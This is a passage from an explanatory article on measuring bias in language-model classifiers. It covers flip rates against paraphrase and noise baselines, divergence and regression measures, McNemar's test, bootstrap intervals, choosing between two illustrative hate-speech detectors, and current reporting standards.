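Yang and colleagues used this control to re-examine earlier claims of bias. The 2025 MedPerturb paper, which introduced a set of patient descriptions, had reported that gender and writing style sway language models more than they sway human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four edits: swapping gender, removing gender, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding colourful language. They compared each edit with paraphrasing across three questions, two models and five measures, for 120 comparisons in total. Only five were statistically significant, all for colourful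 language with the smaller model. Neither gender edit differed significantly from paraphrasing.

The measured effect of colourful language depended on the control. On one question, the smaller model's flip rate for colourful language was 26 percentage points higher than for a control that added a single irrelevant sentence at the start of the text. It was only 17 points higher than for paraphrases of similar length. Even that difference may be slightly too high, because some colourful rewrites were so long that no paraphrase could match their length.

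Yang and colleagues also revisited two other datasets.

- **Q-Pain** tests whether models refuse pain treatment more often to some groups. Its 2021 study found that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, disadvantaged Asian men in particular. In the repeat, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, but for four of the five, a paraphrase of the same patient description also shifted the model's answers significantly.
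- **DiscrimEval** contains yes-or-no decisions about people, such as might arise in lending or hiring. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" from the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 1.00 on average. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no".) None of 14 such changes of race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase.

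These results are weaker evidence against bias than they may seem. In Q-Pain, a significant effect of paraphrasing does not show that the effect of race is the same size or goes the same way. In DiscrimEval, the tests compared the sizes of the shifts but ignored their direction. Paraphrases presumably push some answers up and others down, so their average effect should be close to zero, whereas the average shift for Black people was a full unit in one direction. A test of direction might have detected this difference. The samples were also small, with 50 to 100 items each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, which makes their test stricter. They ask readers to treat a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing" and not as proof of no bias.

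### Measures that detect a small, steady bias

The same method did confirm one bias. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B short professional biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender terms from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. For a model evenly split between the two answers, this would cut the probability from 50% to 38%.

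A shift of 0.5 in log-odds barely affected the flip rate because the models were seldom evenly split between answers. Their log-odds varied across biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift that small rarely changed the final answer. For Qwen3-32B, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for a paraphrase.

Per-item distribution measures detect shifts that do not change the answer. One of them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities P that a model gives its answers before an edit with the probabilities Q that it gives afterwards. With M as the average of the two,

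divergence = ½ × Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is 0.02.

Divergence has no direction, so Yang and colleagues also used regression. They coded each edit as d = +1 for a swap to female and d = −1 for a swap to male, and fitted

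change in log-odds = β × d + error

β is the average shift towards "professor" when the gender swap changes the person to a woman. Random reactions to wording tend to cancel out in this average, leaving any consistent shift. The next table compares the three measures on 1,724 biographies. For the flip rate and the divergence, it gives the gender swap's value minus the paraphrase's.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | p-value | Qwen3-32B | p-value |
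|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | +0.3 points | 0.093 | +0.8 points | 0.001 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | +0.004 | below 0.0001 | +0.006 | below 0.0001 |
| Regression, shift in log-odds | −0.55 | below 10⁻²⁰ | −0.47 | below 10⁻²⁰ |

A tester who measured only the flip rate on 1,724 biographies would have missed the bias in the smaller model. The model's flip rate also became significant with 4,472 biographies, but the excess was still only 0.6 points.

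Yang and colleagues then simulated edits of known strength, starting from the real outputs of the two Llama models. At moderate strengths, the divergence reliably detected the edit, while the flip rate detected it about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate the test allows. The simulation exaggerates this gap somewhat because it calculated the flip rate from randomly drawn answers but the divergence from exact probabilities. The simulated edits also pushed items up or down at random, unlike a bias with a direction, and the simulation didn't include regression.

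The more powerful measures require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Testers can estimate these probabilities by asking the model the same question many times.

### Answers that change between identical runs

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a clinical agent's decisions change when its input stays the same. The agent, a language model, triaged a patient, ordered tests, reassessed, prescribed and wrote up the case. They ran it ten times on identical text for each of 16 invented patients and recorded six yes-or-no outcomes per run. Comparing every pair of runs for the same patient gave 4,320 pairs of answers, of which 374 differed, so the noise floor was 8.7%.

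The average floor hides large differences between decisions. The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Of the 96 combinations of patient and outcome, 75 came out the same in all ten runs, so all the noise came from the other 21. The floor also ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a similar spread across models. Between two runs of one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash changed no answers and DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 32. A floor measured on one model or question is therefore a poor estimate of the floor for another.

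As noted in the comparison with F1 differences, a cue raises the flip rate above the noise only by the square of its effect. To see why, suppose a model calls a comment hateful with probability p, and calls the edited copy hateful with probability q = p + δ. Two runs on the original differ if exactly one of them says "hateful", which has probability 2p(1 − p). For the copy it is 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is

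average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

The original and the copy get different answers with probability

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

flip rate − average floor = p² − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² = δ²

A cue that shifts the probability by 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the flip rate. If testers measure the floor on the originals alone, the flip rate minus the floor is δ(1 − 2p) instead, which can be negative.

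| Probability of "hateful", original | Edited copy | Flip rate | Floor of the original | Average floor | Flip rate minus average floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the cue makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often, so the flip rate falls below the original's floor even though the cue has a real effect.

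Counting flips in each direction can take far fewer pairs than comparing the total flip rate with its floor. Suppose every comment in a test behaves like the one in the second row. A tester would need about 9,300 pairs to distinguish a flip rate of 38% from a floor of 37% at two standard errors, even if the tester knew the floor exactly. But 24% of the pairs would change from "harmless" to "hateful" and only 14% the other way. That net change of 10 points differs from zero by two standard errors with about 150 pairs.

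Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed this by simulating McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction, on pairs with probabilities like those of their main model. When the cue raised every probability by 0.1, the test detected it in 44% of simulations with 100 patients and 94% with 300. When the cue raised the probability for half the patients and lowered it for the other half, the flip rate was nearly the same, but the test detected the cue in only 5% of simulations with 300 patients. Detecting effects that cancel out like this requires running each version of each case many times.

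A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how a flip rate can mislead without a control for noise. With four patients and six outcomes, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. A reworded prompt had contaminated some of these comparisons, including the repeat, so the researchers draw no conclusion about bias.

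Testers can also reduce the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This stopped three of four models running on the researchers' own computer from disagreeing with themselves and cut the fourth's noise floor from 23.8% to 2.7%. A model on a commercial service still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons at that setting. Taking the majority of five answers cut the main model's floor by 39%. However, both changes alter the system under test. At temperature zero, a cue that moves an answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the answer every time, while one that moves it from 0.55 to 0.95 flips nothing. If the deployed system samples its answers at random, the test should too.

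A noise floor measured by repeating the same prompt does not include the effect of rewording it. In Yang and colleagues' patient data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not produce significantly more change than paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in results.

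### An audit whose flip rates match its control rate

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 language models on decisions in ten fields, including hiring, lending, medicine and criminal sentencing. They used three kinds of edit. Demographic edits changed a name, for example from James Smith to Jamal Washington. Authority edits changed the source of a claim, for example from Harvard Medical School to a community college. Framing edits reworded a fact, for example from "95% survived" to "5% died".

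The average flip rate was 2.2% for demographic edits, 5.0% for framing edits and 5.8% for authority edits. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing bias are substantially larger than demographic bias, and that research focuses too narrowly on demographics.

They also ran 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and the answer flipped in about 5% of these. Framing edits therefore flipped answers no more often on average than trivial changes did, and authority edits did so barely more often. Across all three kinds of edit, the models changed their answers in 140 of roughly 3,260 pairs, or 4.3%, which is below the control rate.

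Basu and Chakraborty account for the control by testing each flip rate against 5% instead of zero. They also correct for the large number of tests and publish confidence intervals. These intervals support a narrower claim than the headline, since only three of the 30 combinations of field and edit have intervals wholly above 5%.

| Field and edit | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, authority | 22.6% | 15.7 to 31.5 |
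| Finance, framing | 20.4% | 13.9 to 28.9 |
| Hiring, authority | 10.9% | 6.4 to 18.1 |

Without finance, the averages fall to 3.9% for authority, 3.3% for framing and 1.9% for demographic edits, all below the control rate. The audit gives good evidence that the source and wording of financial information sway these models, and some evidence that credentials sway them in hiring.

A single control rate of 5% can't suit all 11 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B changed only 1.3% of their answers across all the edits, so their control rates are probably far below 5%, and a flip rate of 4% would suggest bias in either. Qwen3-32B changed 7.7%, so its control rate may be higher than 5%. The control also doesn't match the edits in length. Swapping a name changes a word or two, while reframing a fact can change a whole sentence, so some of the gap in flip rates between demographic and framing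 edits may come from how much text changed.

Basu and Chakraborty also infer from the low demographic flip rates that safeguards against demographic bias broadly work. That doesn't follow, because by the δ² result a name could shift every probability by 0.1 and add only one percentage point to the flip rate. Comparing how many flips favoured each group would have been a more sensitive test, but they do not report those counts.

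The paper describes a better control but reports no results from it. For each case, the researchers would make 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. The targeted edit would count as a win if its flip indicator (1 for a flip, 0 otherwise) exceeded the average over the 20 random edits. A share of wins above 55% would be taken as evidence of systematic bias. But an edit that causes no flip can never count as a win, because the average can't be below 0. The share of wins therefore can't exceed the flip rate, so even finance, with a flip rate of 22.6%, would fall below the threshold. Comparing the targeted flip rate with the average flip rate of the random edits would fix this.

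In their audit, Basu and Chakraborty also propose a remedy for bias, in which the model only extracts facts from the text and a fixed rule makes the decision. This cut Kimi-K2.5's flip rate from 5.5% to zero. They do not report whether the new decisions were good, so the drop alone does not show an improvement.

### Edits that change the right answer

The largest effects in that audit raise another problem. One finance example keeps a company's figures the same but attributes a "strong buy" rating to either JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or a retail investor's blog. An investor could reasonably weigh the two ratings differently. If so, the edit changes the evidence, and a model may be right to change its recommendation.

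Invalid edits penalise good models most. If 5 of 100 edits meant to preserve the label reverse the correct answer, a perfect detector has a flip rate of 5%, while a detector that gives every input the same answer has a flip rate of zero.

Some edits keep the correct answer but produce text that people rarely write, like "Male Judge" in the fact-checking study. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled sentence templates with the names of six racial groups and asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. One set of templates described occupations, as in "a Black cartoonist" or "a White cartoonist", so every sentence in that set was neutral.

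Across three sets of templates, many of the models wrongly rated sentences about White people as negative more often than sentences about other groups on average. This happened both with models trained for the task and with models that only received instructions. Kohankhaki and colleagues think this result is an artefact, not evidence that language models are biased against White people. English texts often mention that someone is Black or Asian but usually not that someone is White, an asymmetry linguists call markedness. "A White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and models may react to that.

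The explanation is plausible, and similar irregularities appeared for gender and sexuality, where one group also usually goes unnamed. But Kohankhaki and colleagues call it a conjecture, because testing it properly would require training a language model from scratch on text that labels every group equally often. They measured gaps in error rates, not flips, but the same templates would distort a flip rate. Several models made similar errors on White and African American sentences, so swapping one group for the other might flip few answers, even though both labels make the model more negative.

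They suggest comparing "a White CEO" with "a CEO", or replacing the race with a neutral placeholder. Neither is a perfect baseline, since "a CEO" does not refer only to White people. Where possible, they would take a person's group from records or self-reports, without changing the text.

Checking edits by hand is slow, so many researchers use a language model to judge whether an edit has changed the correct label. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Five models rewrote news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the correct label. Fifteen models then judged whether it had changed, and the researchers compared the models' judgments with those of 90 people.

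Judges from a different model family, with no extra training on the dataset, agreed with people most often. Models trained on the dataset were the best at the ordinary classification task but among the worst at judging edits, so high accuracy on ordinary items does not show that a model can check edited ones.

Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of labels they marked as changed. The judges overestimated the share in some cases and underestimated it in others. For film reviews rewritten by Qwen2.5-7B, people marked 62% as having switched between positive and negative, while the judges marked about 85%. For sentence pairs, where the label shows whether one sentence follows from the other, people marked every label as changed, while the judges marked only 56% to 72%. People rated only 45 items per combination of dataset and rewriting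 model, so a figure such as 62% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and chance may explain part of the gap.

These edits were meant to change the label, but a judge checking that an edit has preserved the label must also label an altered text. The human raters also agreed only moderately with each other (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some edited texts have no clear label, so a tester can have several people check a sample and drop the pairs with unclear labels before calculating the flip rate.

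Age or education can predict whether someone believes a claim, so a model that changes its prediction when a person's age changes may be using real information. Borah and colleagues therefore built a subset of claims that people in the different groups had believed equally often. On those claims, a person's group does not help predict the answer, so a flip is much better evidence that the model relies on a stereotype.

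## What should be reported beside F1, and how would it change the choice of model?

A report on a detector should give F1 with precision and recall, the flip rate with a baseline and the direction of the flips, the F1 difference for each cue, and the number of items used to calculate each figure. The next table gives this information for two hate speech detectors. Both models and their results are invented for illustration.

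### A minimal report

Each model judged 100 hateful and 100 harmless comments, then the same 200 comments with an author's name added. Adding the name does not change any comment's correct label.

| What to report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the originals (precision, recall) | 0.878 (0.86, 0.90) | 0.828 (0.84, 0.82) |
| F1 with the name (precision, recall) | 0.734 (0.90, 0.62) | 0.821 (0.84, 0.80) |
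| F1 difference (95% interval) | 0.144 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.008 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Flip rate when the name is added | 36 of 200 (18%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Flip rate for a paraphrase of matching length | 4 of 200 (2%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Flags removed by the name, flags added | 36, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Harmful flips, helpful flips | 28, 8 | 2, 1 |

A developer who saw only the first line would pick Model A. Precision and recall show that, with the name, A raises 7 false alarms instead of 15 but misses 38 hateful comments instead of 10. The paraphrase line shows that rewording alone does not have this effect on A. B's three flips are no more than its paraphrases cause, so they are not evidence that names affect its predictions.

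Class sizes should be reported because the F1 of a classifier that always gives the same answer depends on them. With 100 comments in each class, always answering "hateful" scores 0.67, and A scores only 0.07 more once the name is added.

Each cue needs its own table. If nine other cues had no effect on A's predictions, its average F1 difference over all ten would be 0.014, which would hide the problem with names.

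For tasks that models often get wrong, the report should also include balanced accuracy and, if the test set has label-changing pairs, the both-correct rate. Zhang and Beheshti want benchmark designers to publish the both-correct rate next to F1, and software vendors to check it before release. They suggest that hospitals require a passing both-correct rate before adopting a model, though this would not replace a trial with clinicians.

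### How certain is the F1 difference?

F1 is a ratio of counts, so no simple formula gives its margin of error. Researchers usually use a bootstrap, which resamples the test set to estimate how much the score would vary across test sets.

To get an interval for an F1 difference, the tester draws 100 hateful and 100 harmless comments at random with replacement, so some comments appear more than once and others not at all. Each comment is kept with both of the classifier's answers, with and without the name. The tester calculates the two F1 scores and the difference between them, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) used 4,000 such samples for each comparison.

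The intervals in the table are a normal approximation to this procedure. Keeping the answers to each original and its copy together makes the interval much narrower for a stable model. If the tester resampled the originals and the copies separately, B's interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.09, four times as wide, because the hard comments in one sample would no longer match those in the other.

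When a comment has several copies, such as one for each of seven groups, the tester should resample whole comments rather than individual copies. Likewise, when one question has several answers, the tester should resample questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which standard errors that accounted for this repetition were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

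A bootstrap can also compare the cue's flip rate with the paraphrase baseline. In each round, Yang and colleagues resample the test items once and calculate both flip rates on that sample. Their p-value is the share of rounds in which the cue flips no more answers than the paraphrase does.

### McNemar's test on harmful and helpful flips

McNemar's test checks whether harmful flips outnumber helpful ones by more than chance would explain. Comments that A judged correctly both times, or wrongly both times, say nothing about a change in accuracy, so the test leaves them out. With *b* harmful flips and *c* helpful ones, the statistic is

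χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 is a correction for small counts, which some researchers omit. For Model A,

χ² = (|28 − 8| − 1)² / (28 + 8) = 361 / 36 = 10.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 10.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The exact version of the test treats each flip as a coin toss, and the chance that 36 tosses split 28 to 8 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.001. Chandrahas's library uses the exact version for fewer than 25 flips.

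Model B's exact p-value is 1, but three flips are too few for the test to find a significant difference. Even if all three had gone the same way, the p-value would be 0.25, and at least six flips are needed to reach significance at the 5% level. The flip rate with an interval is more informative here, because 3 flips out of 200 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 4%. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a comparison of models on medical questions, warns that when there are few flips, a significant result may depend on a handful of cases.

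Used this way, McNemar's test detects a change in accuracy but can miss other effects of a cue. In the earlier example, a greeting caused 12 harmful and 18 helpful flips, which gives a statistic of 25 / 30 = 0.8, far from significant. Yet all 30 flips removed a flag, and comparing flags removed with flags added, 30 against 0, gives a statistic of 28. The report should therefore split the flips both ways, into harmful and helpful and into flags removed and flags added.

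The bootstrap and McNemar's test can also disagree. *TEMPER* (2026) applied both to language models answering maths and science questions with and without emotional wording. Thirteen of the 14 models did significantly worse with the emotional wording on each of two benchmarks. For one small Llama model, McNemar's test found a significant loss, but the bootstrap interval touched zero. Testers should therefore choose the test before they see the results.

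### Where Model B overtakes Model A

On comments without a name, A is right on 175 of 200 (87.5%) and B on 166 (83.0%). With the name, A is right on 155 (77.5%) and B on 165 (82.5%). If a share *s* of the comments in actual use carry a name, the expected accuracies are

Model A: 87.5 − 10 × s

Model B: 83.0 − 0.5 × s

They are equal when 9.5 × s = 4.5, so B becomes the better choice when s rises above 0.47. B is therefore the better choice for a forum that shows the detector the author's name with every comment, although A's F1 is 0.05 higher on the ordinary test. If the developer instead calculates F1 for each mixture of comments, B overtakes A at s = 0.41.

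The calculation assumes that names are equally common in hateful and harmless comments. If people discover that a name helps their comments get past the detector, names will appear mostly in hateful comments. When only hateful comments have names, B becomes the more accurate model once 35% of them do.

Accuracy also counts a missed hateful comment and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is instead *c* times as bad as a false alarm, these are the total harms on 200 comments, with each false alarm counted as 1.

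| | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10c + 15 | 38c + 7 |
| Model B | 18c + 16 | 20c + 15 |

Without the name, A is cheaper by 8c + 1. With it, A is dearer by 18c − 8. The two models cost the same when (1 − s)(8c + 1) = s(18c − 8), which gives

s = (8c + 1) / (26c − 7)

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Share of comments with a name above which B is cheaper |
|---|---|
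| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 33% |
| Very large | 31% |

If a false alarm is more than 2.25 times as bad as a miss, A is the better choice whatever share of comments contain the name, because with the name A flags 7 harmless comments and B flags 15.

The proportion of hateful comments matters in the same way. The test set has equal numbers of each class, but real forums do not. If a share π of the comments is hateful, c in the formula becomes c × π / (1 − π). When one comment in ten is hateful, a miss has to be nine times as bad as a false alarm for the crossing point to return to 47%. If the two errors are equally bad at that proportion, A is the better choice however many comments carry a name. The counts therefore give enough information to make this choice, but F1 alone does not, even when reported with and without the cue.

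The 47% is uncertain because A's lead of 4.5 points on the plain comments is uncertain. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −2 to 11 points, which is wide enough that either model could be better at every share. By the usual formula for two independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size requires about 970 comments. Comparing the models comment by comment usually requires fewer, because both tend to fail on the same hard comments.

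### Someone has to think of the cue

If the testers had tried misspellings instead of names, Model A might have looked perfectly robust. No list of cues is complete, but testers can at least cover every field the real system passes to the detector, such as the author, the date or an earlier verdict, because those fields are known. The paraphrase baseline also helps because it reveals a model that reacts to any rewording, without testers having to guess a cue.

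Some researchers look for weak spots without naming a cue. In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) clustered functions by how a detector of vulnerable code represents them, split each cluster by correct label, and reported the accuracy of the worst group. But the result depends on the number of clusters. One version of the detector had a worst-group accuracy of 0.906 with two clusters and 0.821 with seven. Each model also produces its own clusters, so comparing two models' worst-group scores is hard to justify.

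### What the extra tests cost

Minimal reporting requires extra model queries. With one cue, 200 items require 800 answers: the originals, the copies, the paraphrases and a repeat of the originals to measure noise. Each further cue adds 400. These answers are usually cheap. Marchenko and Somov spent $89.82 on model queries for their whole study, which compared up to 36 prompts on each of three datasets. Precision, recall and the bootstrap need no extra queries because they use answers the developer already has.

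The larger expense is paying people to check that the edits don't change the correct label. A team that can't afford to check every copy could check a random sample and report how many it rejected.

### Choosing the numbers after seeing them

A developer who can choose among ten cues, five measures and different thresholds can nearly always find a result that makes the model look good. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audited 27 papers that evaluate one new class of models. Twelve gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their headline results. At least seven changed the design, the metric or a threshold after an evaluation, and one added its headline metric afterwards.

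A tester who tries ten cues that have no effect has a 40% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction accounts for this by checking the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 / 10, the next below 0.05 / 9, and so on until one fails. Model A's 0.002 would pass the first step. The correction must also count comparisons that the developer ran but did not publish, as Chandrahas stresses.

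Choosing the best of several candidates has the same problem. Marchenko and Somov studied programs that rewrite a model's instructions and keep the version with the best result. On a test of toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst-served group's score by 1.9 points. They then used a bootstrap to simulate 36 prompts with no real advantage. The best of those gained 2.7 points on average, so the published improvement was smaller than chance alone would typically produce.

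The best protection is a short plan, written before the test, that names the cues, the edits, the measures and the correction. Predicting the results is hard, even for experienced researchers. Marchenko and Somov had long experience with these measurements when they wrote down 18 predictions, and they reported that only five held fully and nine failed.

### Training against a published test

Once a set of edited pairs is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the test. The remedy is to publish the method and a few examples, and keep the other pairs private. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. The US standards institute NIST has started a programme that tests models on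 unseen data, beginning with models that read images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Fresh items are not enough if a model can tell which ones were edited. Egea and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each function so that its label changed, then trained a detector on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The share of pairs it got right rose from 4.5% to 95.8%. But almost all the original functions were safe, so almost all the rewrites were vulnerable. In the full collection, a rule that labels every rewrite vulnerable and every original safe gets 96.9% of the pairs right. The detector may not have learned this rule, because the researchers balanced the labels in training, but the test can't rule it out. Testers can check for this problem by training a classifier to tell originals from edits.

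### Worst-group accuracy as an alternative

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of items it classifies least accurately. Researchers often form the groups by combining a cue with a label, such as hateful comments that contain a name. Model A's accuracies on the four groups are 90%, 85%, 62% and 93%, so its worst-group accuracy is 62%. Model B's is 80%.

It gives one number, so it is convenient for ranking models, and it needs no edited copies if the test set already records the groups. It also ignores how common each group is. That suits someone who wants a guarantee for every group, but in the example it always favours B, even if only one comment in a hundred contains a name.

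Without edited copies, a gap between groups may come from differences between the sentences rather than from the cue, as in HateCheck's comparison of groups. The gap also doesn't show flips that cancel out within a group, and neither does F1.

The minimum is also noisy. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that it falls as the number of groups grows, even if the model stays the same. If a model is right 80% of the time in every group and each group has 100 items, chance alone lowers the minimum measured accuracy to about 76% on average with four groups, 74% with ten and 71% with fifty. Averaging the three worst groups reduces this effect.

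Marchenko and Somov measured the effect of this noise on MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Of 22 rewritten prompts, 17 had significantly higher balanced accuracy than the original on the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov split the same answers at random into ten groups and compared the prompts by their lowest group score, none was significantly better. The differences were the same size on average, but each group held only a tenth of the data.

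The worst-scoring group can also change. In a test of toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points. German's score fell slightly and became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. The researchers advise reporting the change for the group that was worst at the start alongside the change in the worst-group score. Four prompts had significantly helped a group that was worst at the start, but none of the gains held when the researchers reran those prompts on two other models.

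Worst-group accuracy therefore works better as an addition to the template than as a replacement. It is most useful when the groups are few, large and fixed in advance.

### What checklists and standards require

Few bodies require any of this, and the main checklists and guidelines do not require a flip rate or an F1 difference for publication.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the work on text classifiers, makes authors complete a checklist of 23 questions. The questions cover limitations, risks, descriptive statistics and whether results come from a single run, but not whether a classifier's answers change when an irrelevant detail of the input does. Adding a question about this might not achieve much by itself. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) found that 44.9% of the explanations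 for a "no" in main-track papers at EMNLP 2025, an ACL conference, were empty or at most ten words long, though ten words can sometimes be enough. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tells reviewers in its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) that a "no" on the NeurIPS checklist is typically not grounds for rejection.

The closest thing to a formal standard is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022. BSI's entry for it, *Information technology. Artificial Intelligence. Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), gives its scope as methods for measuring how well machine learning models classify, and lists it as under review. The contents list from Standards Australia includes McNemar's test, two corrections for multiple comparisons and a chapter on reporting. An organisation that follows the specification therefore has a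 recognised basis for the statistics above, but it would still have to decide to test for cues.

Official guidance is voluntary and mostly does not address what to report beside F1. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft guide to testing language models and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations design their own assessments without prescribing measures. The guide from the International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to choose between precision and recall according to their purpose and to check that they have enough test items. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose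 AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. Reporting a flip rate could help to meet that broad demand, but the code does not mention flip rates.

Buyers will usually have to ask for these figures. The most useful thing to request is the model's answer to every original and every edited copy, because those answers and the correct labels are enough to calculate every line of the template.
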